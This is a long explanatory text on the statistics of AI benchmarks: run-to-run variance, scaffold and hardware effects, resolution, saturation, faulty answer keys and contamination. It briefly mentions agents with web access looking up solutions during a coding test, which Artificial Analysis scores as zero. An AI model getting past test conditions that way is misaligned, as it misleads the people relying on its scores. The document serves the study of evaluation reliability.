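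Three laboratories are too few to estimate a spread precisely. If we treat them as random draws from a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points for the 0.9-point spread and from 1.8 to 21 points for the 3.4-point spread. These intervals overlap so much that we couldn't conclude from the scores alone that debugging helped. The better evidence is that the institutes found the faults and saw Singapore's score change when they removed them.

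### Rerunning an agent in one laboratory

Unlike a GSM8K problem, which needs one short reply, an agent task may take dozens of steps, and a chance difference at an early step can change the later ones. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, includes a task on which one model earned 19 of 28 points in its best run and none in its worst. The software started from an identical state each time, so the difference came from the model's sampling, which can affect choices such as which application it opens first or whether it retries a failed step.

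Over a whole benchmark, good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out. Six runs of *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, on a set of 300 software bugs gave success rates between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. The set of solved tasks varied much more than the total. An average run solved about 54 tasks, but the six runs together solved 98 different ones.

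*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The study ran every combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, roughly 0.7 to 1.8 points, is more useful than this range because the range grows with the number of runs (ten draws from a bell curve span about three standard deviations on average). Many papers report an improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run of each system, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that some of these improvements may be noise.

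Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, didn't make the results steadier for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they are processing, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Zero temperature did sharply lower the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 31.4% on the minimal scaffold at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

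The scaffold affects scores much more than all of this. Devstral-2 scored 63.8% at zero temperature on the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 35.4% on R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one. Qwen3-32B did better on R2E-Gym, scoring 22.3% compared with 16.4% on the minimal scaffold. If one laboratory used the minimal scaffold and another used R2E-Gym, no single correction could make their scores comparable, because moving to R2E-Gym raises Qwen3-32B's score by about 6 points and lowers Devstral-2's by about 28.

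#### Requiring every answer to be right

For some purposes, the variation between attempts is what we want to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when all four answers in a family had to be right.

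Independent errors would account for most of that drop. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four out of four right 0.97⁴ of the time, or 88.5%. If the errors were concentrated in a few families, the model would still get about 97% of families completely right, so the errors must be spread across many families. Weaker models do much worse. For one of the 18, the share of families with at least one right answer was 80 percentage points higher than the share with four right answers.

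The 86% combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model can fail because it answers the same question differently on another try, or because a variant is worded or drawn differently. Kelly and colleagues selected questions partly for how surprising a failure would be, so the models would probably do better on a random sample of easy questions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that agents often cope well with real technical faults, such as a service that doesn't respond in time, but can fail when someone rephrases the instructions without changing their meaning. The researchers, who also found that agents' reliability had improved only slightly over two years, ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

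The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark distort some reliability measures more than the average score. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it as a failure. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures after the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors.

### What makes up the laboratory effect

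The network's second exercise, in February 2025, covered conversations in several languages, and the third tested agents. Singapore led one half of the third exercise, which tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Two model graders in that half disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The UK led the other half, which is more informative about the effects of settings because the participants changed them one at a time.

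In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models (E and F in the report) hacking puzzles from two benchmarks: Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and the easier Intercode, with 79. The standard settings were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

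Models E and F both scored lower on Intercode with two alternative prompts, one asking for more explicit reasoning and the other adding a worked example. Model E's score fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8% respectively, and model F's from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The testers then fitted a hierarchical model with the UK institute's HiBayES package and found no significant effect of the prompt. However, the version of the hierarchical model they chose seems to estimate one prompt effect for both AI models and both benchmarks together. A drop that occurs mainly on Intercode could easily go undetected, so the results don't settle whether the prompts mattered.

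Higher temperatures lowered model E's scores but barely changed F's. E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between temperatures of 0.55 and 1.15. F was probably less affected because its default settings stopped it from choosing very improbable words at any temperature. (The report's list of key findings swaps the two models by mistake.) A laboratory that ran both models at 1.15 would therefore find a different gap between them than one that ran both at 0.55.

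Doubling the token limit to 5 million made almost no difference. Model E used its whole allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. Removing the tool for running Python, or the one for typing system commands, had no significant effect either, because each model used the remaining tool to reach the missing one. Without the Python tool, however, E's token use on Intercode rose 13-fold and F's 120-fold, so a laboratory with a tighter limit might well have seen the scores collapse.

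Whether a model solved a task often depended on luck. Over ten attempts, Model E had mixed results on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, solving them in some attempts but not in others, and Model F had mixed results on 45. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

#### Faults in the environment

The participants also searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. These faults didn't necessarily cause the failures, and Seah and colleagues note that better models could probably have found a way around most of them. They confirmed some cases by hand. On one task, both models failed all ten times, and at least one attempt failed because the virtual machine couldn't find a web address that opened normally in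 a browser. On another, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

These two faults belong to different terms of the ISO model. The blocked web address is part of one laboratory's B. Another laboratory with open internet access would get a higher score, and the difference might prompt someone to look for the cause. The wrong file name is in the benchmark itself, so every laboratory that downloads the task gets the same error. This lowers m, and comparing results between laboratories will not reveal it.

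### Hardware limits

Coding agents usually work inside a container, a sealed-off software environment with a fixed allowance of memory and processor time. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with different allowances. The score was 6 points higher with the most generous allowance than with the least generous, a difference larger than the gap between neighbouring models at the top of many leaderboards. Random variation alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

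The 6 points have two sources, infrastructure errors and tasks that agents can solve only with more resources. With exactly the resources that the benchmark specifies, 5.8% of attempts ended in an infrastructure error, such as a container running out of memory and shutting down. This fell to 2.1% with three times the resources and to 0.5% with the most generous allowance. But tripling the resources didn't clearly change the score, so many of the attempts that crashed would probably have failed anyway. ZenML's summary of the work, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), explains that the score rose beyond that point because agents could now solve tasks they couldn't solve before. For example, an agent with plenty of memory can install a large software library and use it, while one with little memory has to write code that needs less.

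A container that crashes at random interferes with the measurement, like a warm micrometer in the VIM's example of measuring a metal rod. Extra memory that allows a different solution is more like a warm rod, because it changes the quantity being measured. More reliable computers would fix the crashes, but the definition of the measurand needs to specify how much memory is allowed.

Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to reset the benchmark's limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. They also raised the time limit to eight hours for every task, repaired 19 tasks and removed 8. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time, although Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes does.

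The benchmark's version numbers now show which old results are still comparable. A change in the first digit means that the tasks or the environment have changed, so everybody must rerun the test. A change in the second means that only the grading has changed, so testers can regrade the answers they already have. After a change in the third, the old scores are still comparable.

### Repeating the test on a later day

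Intermediate precision is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats the same procedure over a longer period. It matters for AI because most testers reach models through a company's servers, and the company can change what runs there without changing the model's name.

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to use a language model as a grader and first tested whether it gave consistent results. They asked it to rank ten candidate solutions and sent an identical request the next day. They had decided in advance that agreement between the two rankings had to reach 0.99, but it was 0.78. They found no technical fault in their records of the requests and replies.

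When Zhu and Zhang repeated requests within one day, the agreement was 0.805, against 0.800 for repeats on different days. Unannounced overnight updates to the model could therefore explain little of the instability, which was already present in same-day repeatability. Four providers in three jurisdictions had similarly low agreement, typically between 0.74 and 0.88. The researchers then ran a model on their own server, using software designed to give the same result however the server groups its requests. This reduced disagreement while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose more than eightfold when other requests arrived at the same time.

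A grader that only has to pass or fail clear-cut answers should do better than this. The differences between some candidates in the ranking task were millions of times smaller than the grader's noise, and swapping any two of the ten changes the ranking. Zhu and Zhang say their task was close to a worst case. They recommend running a small pilot to measure the noise before setting a threshold, and estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that their own threshold could not be met.

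Models may change rank even when their scores are steady. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the same structure from a prompt, then redrew the set of prompts at random many times and ranked the models again each time. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the redraws, the top two each kept their places in 68%, and the four in the middle kept theirs in 27% to 48%. The first-placed model had results for only three prompts.

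Some of the variation came from the analysis rather than the models. Sarkar had collected the data in several rounds and needed a rule for handling prompts that appeared in more than one round. Two equally reasonable rules gave different results for four of the eight models and changed the study's main figure by 7 points. Two analysts with the same data could therefore have disagreed by more than the US and Singapore did on GSM8K before they debugged their code.

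Nobody can now repeat Sarkar's measurements, because the provider withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks. Sarkar saved 293 of the raw outputs, so other researchers can still check the analysis.

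## How small a difference between models can a benchmark detect?

Rerunning a benchmark can change a model's score by a point or two, so a small gap between two models may be due to chance. People often call the smallest gap a benchmark can detect its resolution, but the word covers three quantities that behave differently.

### Three meanings of resolution

The simplest limit is the *step*, the smallest amount by which a score can change. It depends only on the number of items, so on the 200-item chemistry benchmark it is half a percentage point.

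Under the VIM's definition, resolution is instead the change in the measured quantity, here a model's ability, needed to move the expected score. JCGM's *[VIM3] 4.14 resolution* notes that this can depend on the value of the quantity, and on a benchmark it depends heavily on the model's ability. Suppose all 200 chemistry items are equally difficult and a model's chance of passing follows the ability-minus-difficulty formula. If the model's ability equals the difficulty, its expected score is 50%, and a gain of 0.02 units of ability adds half a point. If its ability is 4 units higher, the expected score is 98.2%, and adding half a point takes 0.33 units, about 16 times as much. At 5.5 units higher, the expected score is 99.6%, and no improvement can add half a point.

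The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true gap between two models that the test can reliably distinguish from chance. It depends on both precision and the items.

Rerunning the same items reduces the detectable difference, but only down to a limit. Adding items of the same kind reduces both the detectable difference and the step between possible scores. Making the expected score respond more strongly to ability requires items of a more suitable difficulty.

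### The word-similarity study

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) proposed treating AI benchmarks as measuring instruments. They pointed out that a physicist wouldn't report a length without knowing the instrument's precision and resolution, whereas AI researchers often compared two systems without checking whether the benchmark could measure the difference between them.

Their example was WS353, a list of 353 pairs of words, each rated for similarity by 13 to 16 people on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers rank the pairs by average human rating and score a system by how closely its own ranking matches, with 1 for a perfect match. Ratings of the same pair varied widely, with an average standard deviation of 1.7 points.

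Welty and colleagues built a second test to find the resolution. People saw two word pairs at a time and said which was more similar, or whether they were equally similar. The average ratings of "computer–keyboard" and "planet–sun" differ by 0.4, and 80% of the raters called them equally similar. "Baseball–season" is rated 3.09 above "media–gain", and 92% called it more similar. The two tests agreed 95% of the time once the average ratings were at least 1.8 apart, so the resolution was 1.8 on a 10-point scale. Of the 61,425 differences between word pairs, 33,359 are larger than that. This is 54%, though the researchers describe it as less than half. The remaining differences are too small to resolve, so much of the order that systems have to reproduce is arbitrary.

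The figure of 1.8 applies to word pairs, not to the systems under test. To compare systems, Welty and colleagues took four with published scores from 0.739 to 0.841 and recalculated each score against one human rater at a time. The results varied so much from rater to rater that no two systems differed significantly, and the researchers concluded that WS353 couldn't separate the four.

That conclusion may be too strong. The published statistics match a test that treats two systems' results as unrelated, although the same raters judged both. When the researchers collected the ratings again, twice, the four systems kept the same order each time. But the scores fell so far that the best system got 0.670 on the last set, below the worst system's 0.739 on the original. At least for these word pairs, systems could therefore be compared only by scores from the same set of ratings.

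### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take the same test, they share the luck in the choice of items, and much of it cancels if we subtract one model's result from the other's item by item. Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable difference in such a paired comparison. With n items and K runs of each, it is

2.8 × √((V + 2S/K) / n)

V is the variance across items in the gap between the two models' success rates. S is the average variance within an item, which we assume is the same for both models. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time, so we count a difference as detected when the observed gap exceeds that threshold. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall below the threshold in half of all tests. A true gap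 0.84 standard errors larger would be detected 80% of the time.

In Miller's example, n is 198, V is 1/9 and S is 1/6. One run of each item gives a minimum detectable difference of 13.2 points, and ten runs give 7.5. Endless reruns would still leave 6.6 points, because they can't reduce V. Detecting a gap of 3 points would take 969 items even if reruns had removed all the noise in the answers, and about 3,900 items with a single run. (Miller gets V by assuming success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions actually give 1/12, which lowers the 969 to 727.)

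Rerunning a benchmark helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Subtracting the models' scores on the same items cancels much of the variation due to the choice of items, but none of the variation due to chance in the answers. Wang found, from millions of answers across many evaluations, that chance in the answers usually causes more variation in paired comparisons than the choice of items does.

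Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that too small a test also exaggerates the gaps it detects. In Miller's example with one run, a gap has to reach 9.3 points to count as significant. If one model is truly 3 points better, any significant lead for that model will be at least three times the true gap.

For single runs marked pass or fail, V + 2S is roughly the share of items on which the two models disagree, which is easy to count. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a routing benchmark in twelve languages, uses this shortcut with a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42. Its top five systems disagree on 3.6% of the 322 items on average, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.42 × √(0.036/322), or 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is smaller, at 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, and two systems that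 disagree on a quarter of them would need to be 34 points apart for the difference to be detectable, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

### The six-item floor

For small benchmarks there is an exact test, a version of McNemar's test, which also shows the smallest gap that could ever count as significant. Items that both models pass or both fail don't favour either model, so the test uses only the items on which they disagree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. Suppose there are m disagreements and all of them favour model A. The chance of that is (1/2)^m, and since B could equally have won them all, the probability of a result this one-sided is

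p = 2(1/2)^m

If two models disagree on five items and the same model is right on all five, p = 0.0625, which misses the usual 5% threshold. With six such items, p = 0.031. A model therefore has to lead by at least six items, or 6/n in accuracy on a benchmark of n items, for the difference to be significant.

A lead of six items is enough only if model B never correctly answers an item that model A gets wrong. If B does so on three items, A must correctly answer twelve that B gets wrong, which is a lead of nine. This minimum lead applies to differences in generalized accuracy, not benchmark accuracy.

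Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, applied the test to results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent runs. They could compare 34 runs on 48 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The smallest difference the test can detect, six tasks, is 12.5 percentage points on this benchmark. But real agents each solve some tasks that the other fails, and in simulations based on the observed disagreements, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of detection.

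The best run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a difference of seven tasks. A buyer can't conclude from these data that the more expensive agent is better, or that the two are equal. Srinivasan and Menzies could rule out a difference of more than 10 points for only 4.8% of the pairs of runs.

With 33 usable tasks on AssistantBench, two runs must differ by at least 18.2 points to pass the test, but the best and worst of the 32 runs are only 15.2 points apart. No pair could have passed, whatever the pattern of disagreements, so the ranking on that benchmark has no statistical support.

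### Testing many pairs

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. With 34 runs there are 561 pairs to compare, so if all the runs were equally good, a 5% rate would produce up to 28 false differences.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.000089, so a significant result requires 15 disagreements in one direction instead of six, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 12.5 to 31.3 points. Someone who decided in advance to test only the 33 pairs of neighbours in the ranking would need 11 disagreements, or 22.9 points. A buyer comparing just two models would need no correction, provided they chose the pair before seeing the scores.

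The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is milder. It is designed to keep false differences to about 5% of those reported, rather than to prevent any at all. The last three columns of the table below show the share of pairs each approach left unresolved in Srinivasan and Menzies's data.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor (points) | Gap for 80% detection (points) | No correction | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
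|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 21.0% | 21.9% | 36.2% |
| GAIA | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 31.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| SciCode | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 68.1% | 79.8% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 36.9% | 40.1% | 62.6% |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 58.7% | 67.5% | 95.4% |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

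Whether a benchmark can rank a group of models depends on how different the models are, as well as on the number of tasks. SciCode has more tasks than SWE-bench Verified Mini but resolves almost no pairs, because its best and worst runs are only 9.2 points apart.

Large benchmarks can also fail to distinguish the top models, whose scores are close. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 items, and found that four of the nine gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were too small to resolve. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correction.

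### Saturation

A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg shows 150 for everyone heavier than that. Weighing a heavier person a hundred times gives the same reading each time and doesn't show how far over 150 kg they are. Metrologists define *sensitivity* as the change in a reading divided by the change in the quantity that caused it, so this scale's sensitivity is zero above 150 kg. CEOS's *Sensitivity of a Measuring System*, a glossary entry from an international committee on Earth-observation satellites, notes that sensitivity can vary with the value being measured.

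A benchmark gradually gets worse at separating models as their scores approach the maximum. Under the ability-minus-difficulty formula, a small gain in ability raises the chance p of passing an item by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time and 0.0099 for one it passes 99% of the time, about 25 times less. The noise on the easier item is also smaller, but only by a factor of five, so it takes about 25 such items to measure ability as precisely as one item at 50%. Items that nearly every model fails are uninformative for the same reason, so a benchmark can be too hard to separate weak models.

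The stop isn't always at 100%. On the chemistry benchmark with six wrong entries in the answer key, a perfect chemist would score 97%.

#### A saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark *saturated* when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to that maximum, the paper calls the benchmark *stagnated*, and better models may spread the scores out again.

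Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 when the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the difference grows relative to SE. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more "high" and 0.9 or more "very high". The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, and very high for 14 of those 29.

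These counts depend on an unusual way of calculating SE. Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a benchmark with 10,000 items, the index treats it as having 100 items, so SE is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which is high saturation. With the real number of items, SE is 0.44 points and the gap is 4.5 standard errors, so the benchmark clearly separates the two models.

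When the researchers used the real n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although the order from most to least saturated was much the same (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated. It also can't be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling.

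Benchmark age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of the index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes n. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so a real benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

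If a benchmark covers a task well and every leading model scores close to the true ceiling, saturation means that the models can do the task, but the benchmark is no longer useful for ranking them.

#### Comparing models on items they all solve

The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is a harder one, which takes time to write and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, tests using the models' transcripts instead. Two models that both solve a problem may solve it differently, and the better model's reasoning or tool use may show signs of its greater ability.

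The researchers simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, they took the models of the previous half-year as references and called an item saturated if the three strongest references all solved it. They collected transcripts in which newer models had solved these items, so pass marks couldn't distinguish the models. A language model judge compared the transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used the references, whose abilities they knew, to convert its judgments into estimates of ability. To check the estimates, they measured each new model's ability on the harder items that they hadn't given the judge.

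Across 16 models and four subjects, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the references. The square roots of these errors are about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability. The baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the tendency of newer models to be stronger. But three other ways of using the transcripts, such as having a judge score each one by itself, had mean squared errors of 0.86 to 1.01 and weren't significantly better. The gain from pairwise judging was significant in coding and hacking but not in science or mathematics.

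The method failed badly on the first models trained to reason at length before answering, which appeared in early 2025 and were much better at mathematics than the references. The judge's estimates for these models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning text only about halved the error. The method therefore missed a sudden jump in ability, which is what a safety team would most want to be warned about.

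### What decimal places imply

Leaderboards often print scores to one or more decimal places. A score of 76.4% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified describes that run exactly, because it means 382 passes. But the standard error for a random sample of 500 tasks is 1.9 points at that score, so even the 6 is doubtful as an estimate of how well the model would do on other tasks, though readers tend to assume that every printed digit is meaningful.

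Jarmak describes a tool for testing coding agents that gave scores to three decimal places and showed one configuration leading another by 0.054. The lead came from one of the five tasks, where the difference was 0.300. When Jarmak ran both configurations three more times on all five tasks, the overall lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. The two configurations scored exactly the same on the task that had produced the original lead.

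Ranks can suggest precision that isn't there, even though they are whole numbers. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates a range of plausible ranks for each model and groups models whose ranges overlap into tiers. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier contains 13 models if the ranges cover 80% of each model's possible ranks, 24 if they cover 95%, and 29 if they cover 99%. When the grader is a language model, its inconsistency adds to the uncertainty. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined leaderboards graded this way, each with ten models, and found that four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were within the noise.

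Rounding every score to a whole number would remove the false precision but also some real information, since two models that disagree on very few items can differ reliably by less than a point. Printing the standard error beside the score avoids that loss. To let readers compare two models, a leaderboard would also have to publish each model's result on every item, because total scores don't show how many items the models disagreed on.

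## How can systematic error be found when the true score is unknown?

The standard error reported with a score measures only chance variation, not error that stays the same every time. On the 200-item chemistry benchmark, six wrong entries in the answer key lowered a strong model's score from 78% to 75%. The 95% interval around 75% runs from about 69% to 81%, so it includes 78%. Using 20,000 items with the same proportion of wrong entries would make the score more precise but leave the bias at three points. The interval would then run from 74.4% to 75.6%, which excludes the correct score of 78%.

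Real leaderboards have the same problem. Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, lists a top score of 54.80 ± 1.94. The ± matches the 95% interval for a random sample of that size. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the original benchmark and on a corrected version. Scores were 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, a difference of about four or five times the ±.

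With no equivalent of a standard weight, testers have to think of particular faults that could bias a score and look for each one.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

A wrong answer key usually lowers scores because it marks correct answers as wrong, while tests that are too lenient raise scores by passing bad answers. Experts can find wrong keys by re-examining the items that good models keep failing.

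OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the problem report and the unrepaired code, and writes a repair. The model passes a task only if its repaired code passes every hidden test, including tests from the original programmers' repair. OpenAI had screened the tasks in 2024, when three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

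The auditors took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, requiring details that weren't in the description. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In 26 tasks the tests were too broad and checked for extra features. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics function, but the original programmers fixed three faults at once and the tests check all three. The other seven tasks had assorted problems.

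The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a good model found hard. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362. A model that repaired every fault properly, but couldn't guess the unstated requirements, would therefore score at most about 84%. The audit could mainly find tests that reject correct repairs. Tests that pass bad repairs would mostly affect tasks that o3 appeared to solve, which the auditors didn't examine.

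#### From Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced HLE in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because leading models already scored above 90% on popular older benchmarks. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 questions. Scale Labs explains that the organisers sent human reviewers only the 13,000 that several leading models had answered incorrectly.

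This filter kept the benchmark difficult, but it probably also raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Models rarely match a wrong key, so a question that has one will nearly always count as difficult. Suppose 5% of the submissions, or 3,500 questions, had wrong keys. Almost all of them would pass the filter and make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed, leaving the reviewers to catch them.

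The reviewers cut the set to 2,700 public questions. The organisers then ran a bounty programme for reporting errors, removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, added some replacements, and finalised the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025.

Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba found that many faults remained. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, several models attempted it eight times to show where their answers differed from the key, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether it passed. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the flawed questions that seemed repairable, and a final group chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 went into an "uncertain" set because the experts couldn't settle whether they were valid. Scores rose by 30 to 40 points where the original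 question or answer was wrong. If scores on the other questions barely changed, the wrong ones made up between a sixth and a third of those tested.

HLE's developers have also revised it. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated version of HLE-Rolling, which it keeps correcting with advice from outside experts. Researchers are meant to switch to it when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which mistakes in the benchmark hide further progress. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes another version, HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 refined questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge.

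To isolate the bias from wrong answer keys, a tester would have to mark the same stored answers twice, once with the original key and once with the corrected one. Subtracting a model's HLE score from its HLE-Diamond score doesn't isolate that bias, because the two sets contain different questions. Artificial Analysis ran only HLE's 2,158 text-only questions, whereas 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions have images. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those 272 but is still marked on all 1,000, so it can't score much above 73% unless it can answer some of the 272 from the text alone.

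### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the items or their solutions. This raises the score, because the model can reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out.

OpenAI first noticed this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task, which involves the Django software, needs an "edit_only" parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django version 4.1.

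OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of each model. One grader rated how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers.

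These replies prove exposure but don't show how many points it added, and OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks. If all 31 of the near-impossible passes came from memory, contamination would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Flawed tests lower the score and contamination raises it, so a plausible score can contain two large errors that partly cancel. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found less frequent and less severe contamination. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

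An agent with web access can also look up a solution during the test. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis gives a score of zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for doing so.

#### Comparing old and new items

Testers without access to the training data can write new items and compare scores:

score on old items − score on new items = effect of exposure + effect of every other difference between the sets

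Suppose a model scores 80% on the old items and 72% on the new ones. The 8-point gap could be due to contamination, or the new items could be harder. An older model, trained before anyone published either set, can help separate the two. If it scores 60% and 55%, the new items are about 5 points harder for it, which leaves 3 points that may be due to contamination. This assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful when one of them is close to the maximum score.

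Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets the stricter condition that someone who sees only the text of an item should do no better than chance at telling which set it came from. Sets divided by date usually fail this test because topics and vocabulary change. In earlier research that Braun cites, a classifier could separate the "seen" and "unseen" passages of WikiMIA, a popular test set, without using the language model under test. A contamination detector that does well on such a set may only be detecting when the text was written.

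Developers can satisfy the condition exactly by dividing one pool of items at random and training a model on half of them. Outsiders can instead commission a matched set. GSM1k, for example, was built to match the school mathematics problems in GSM8K on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of answer.

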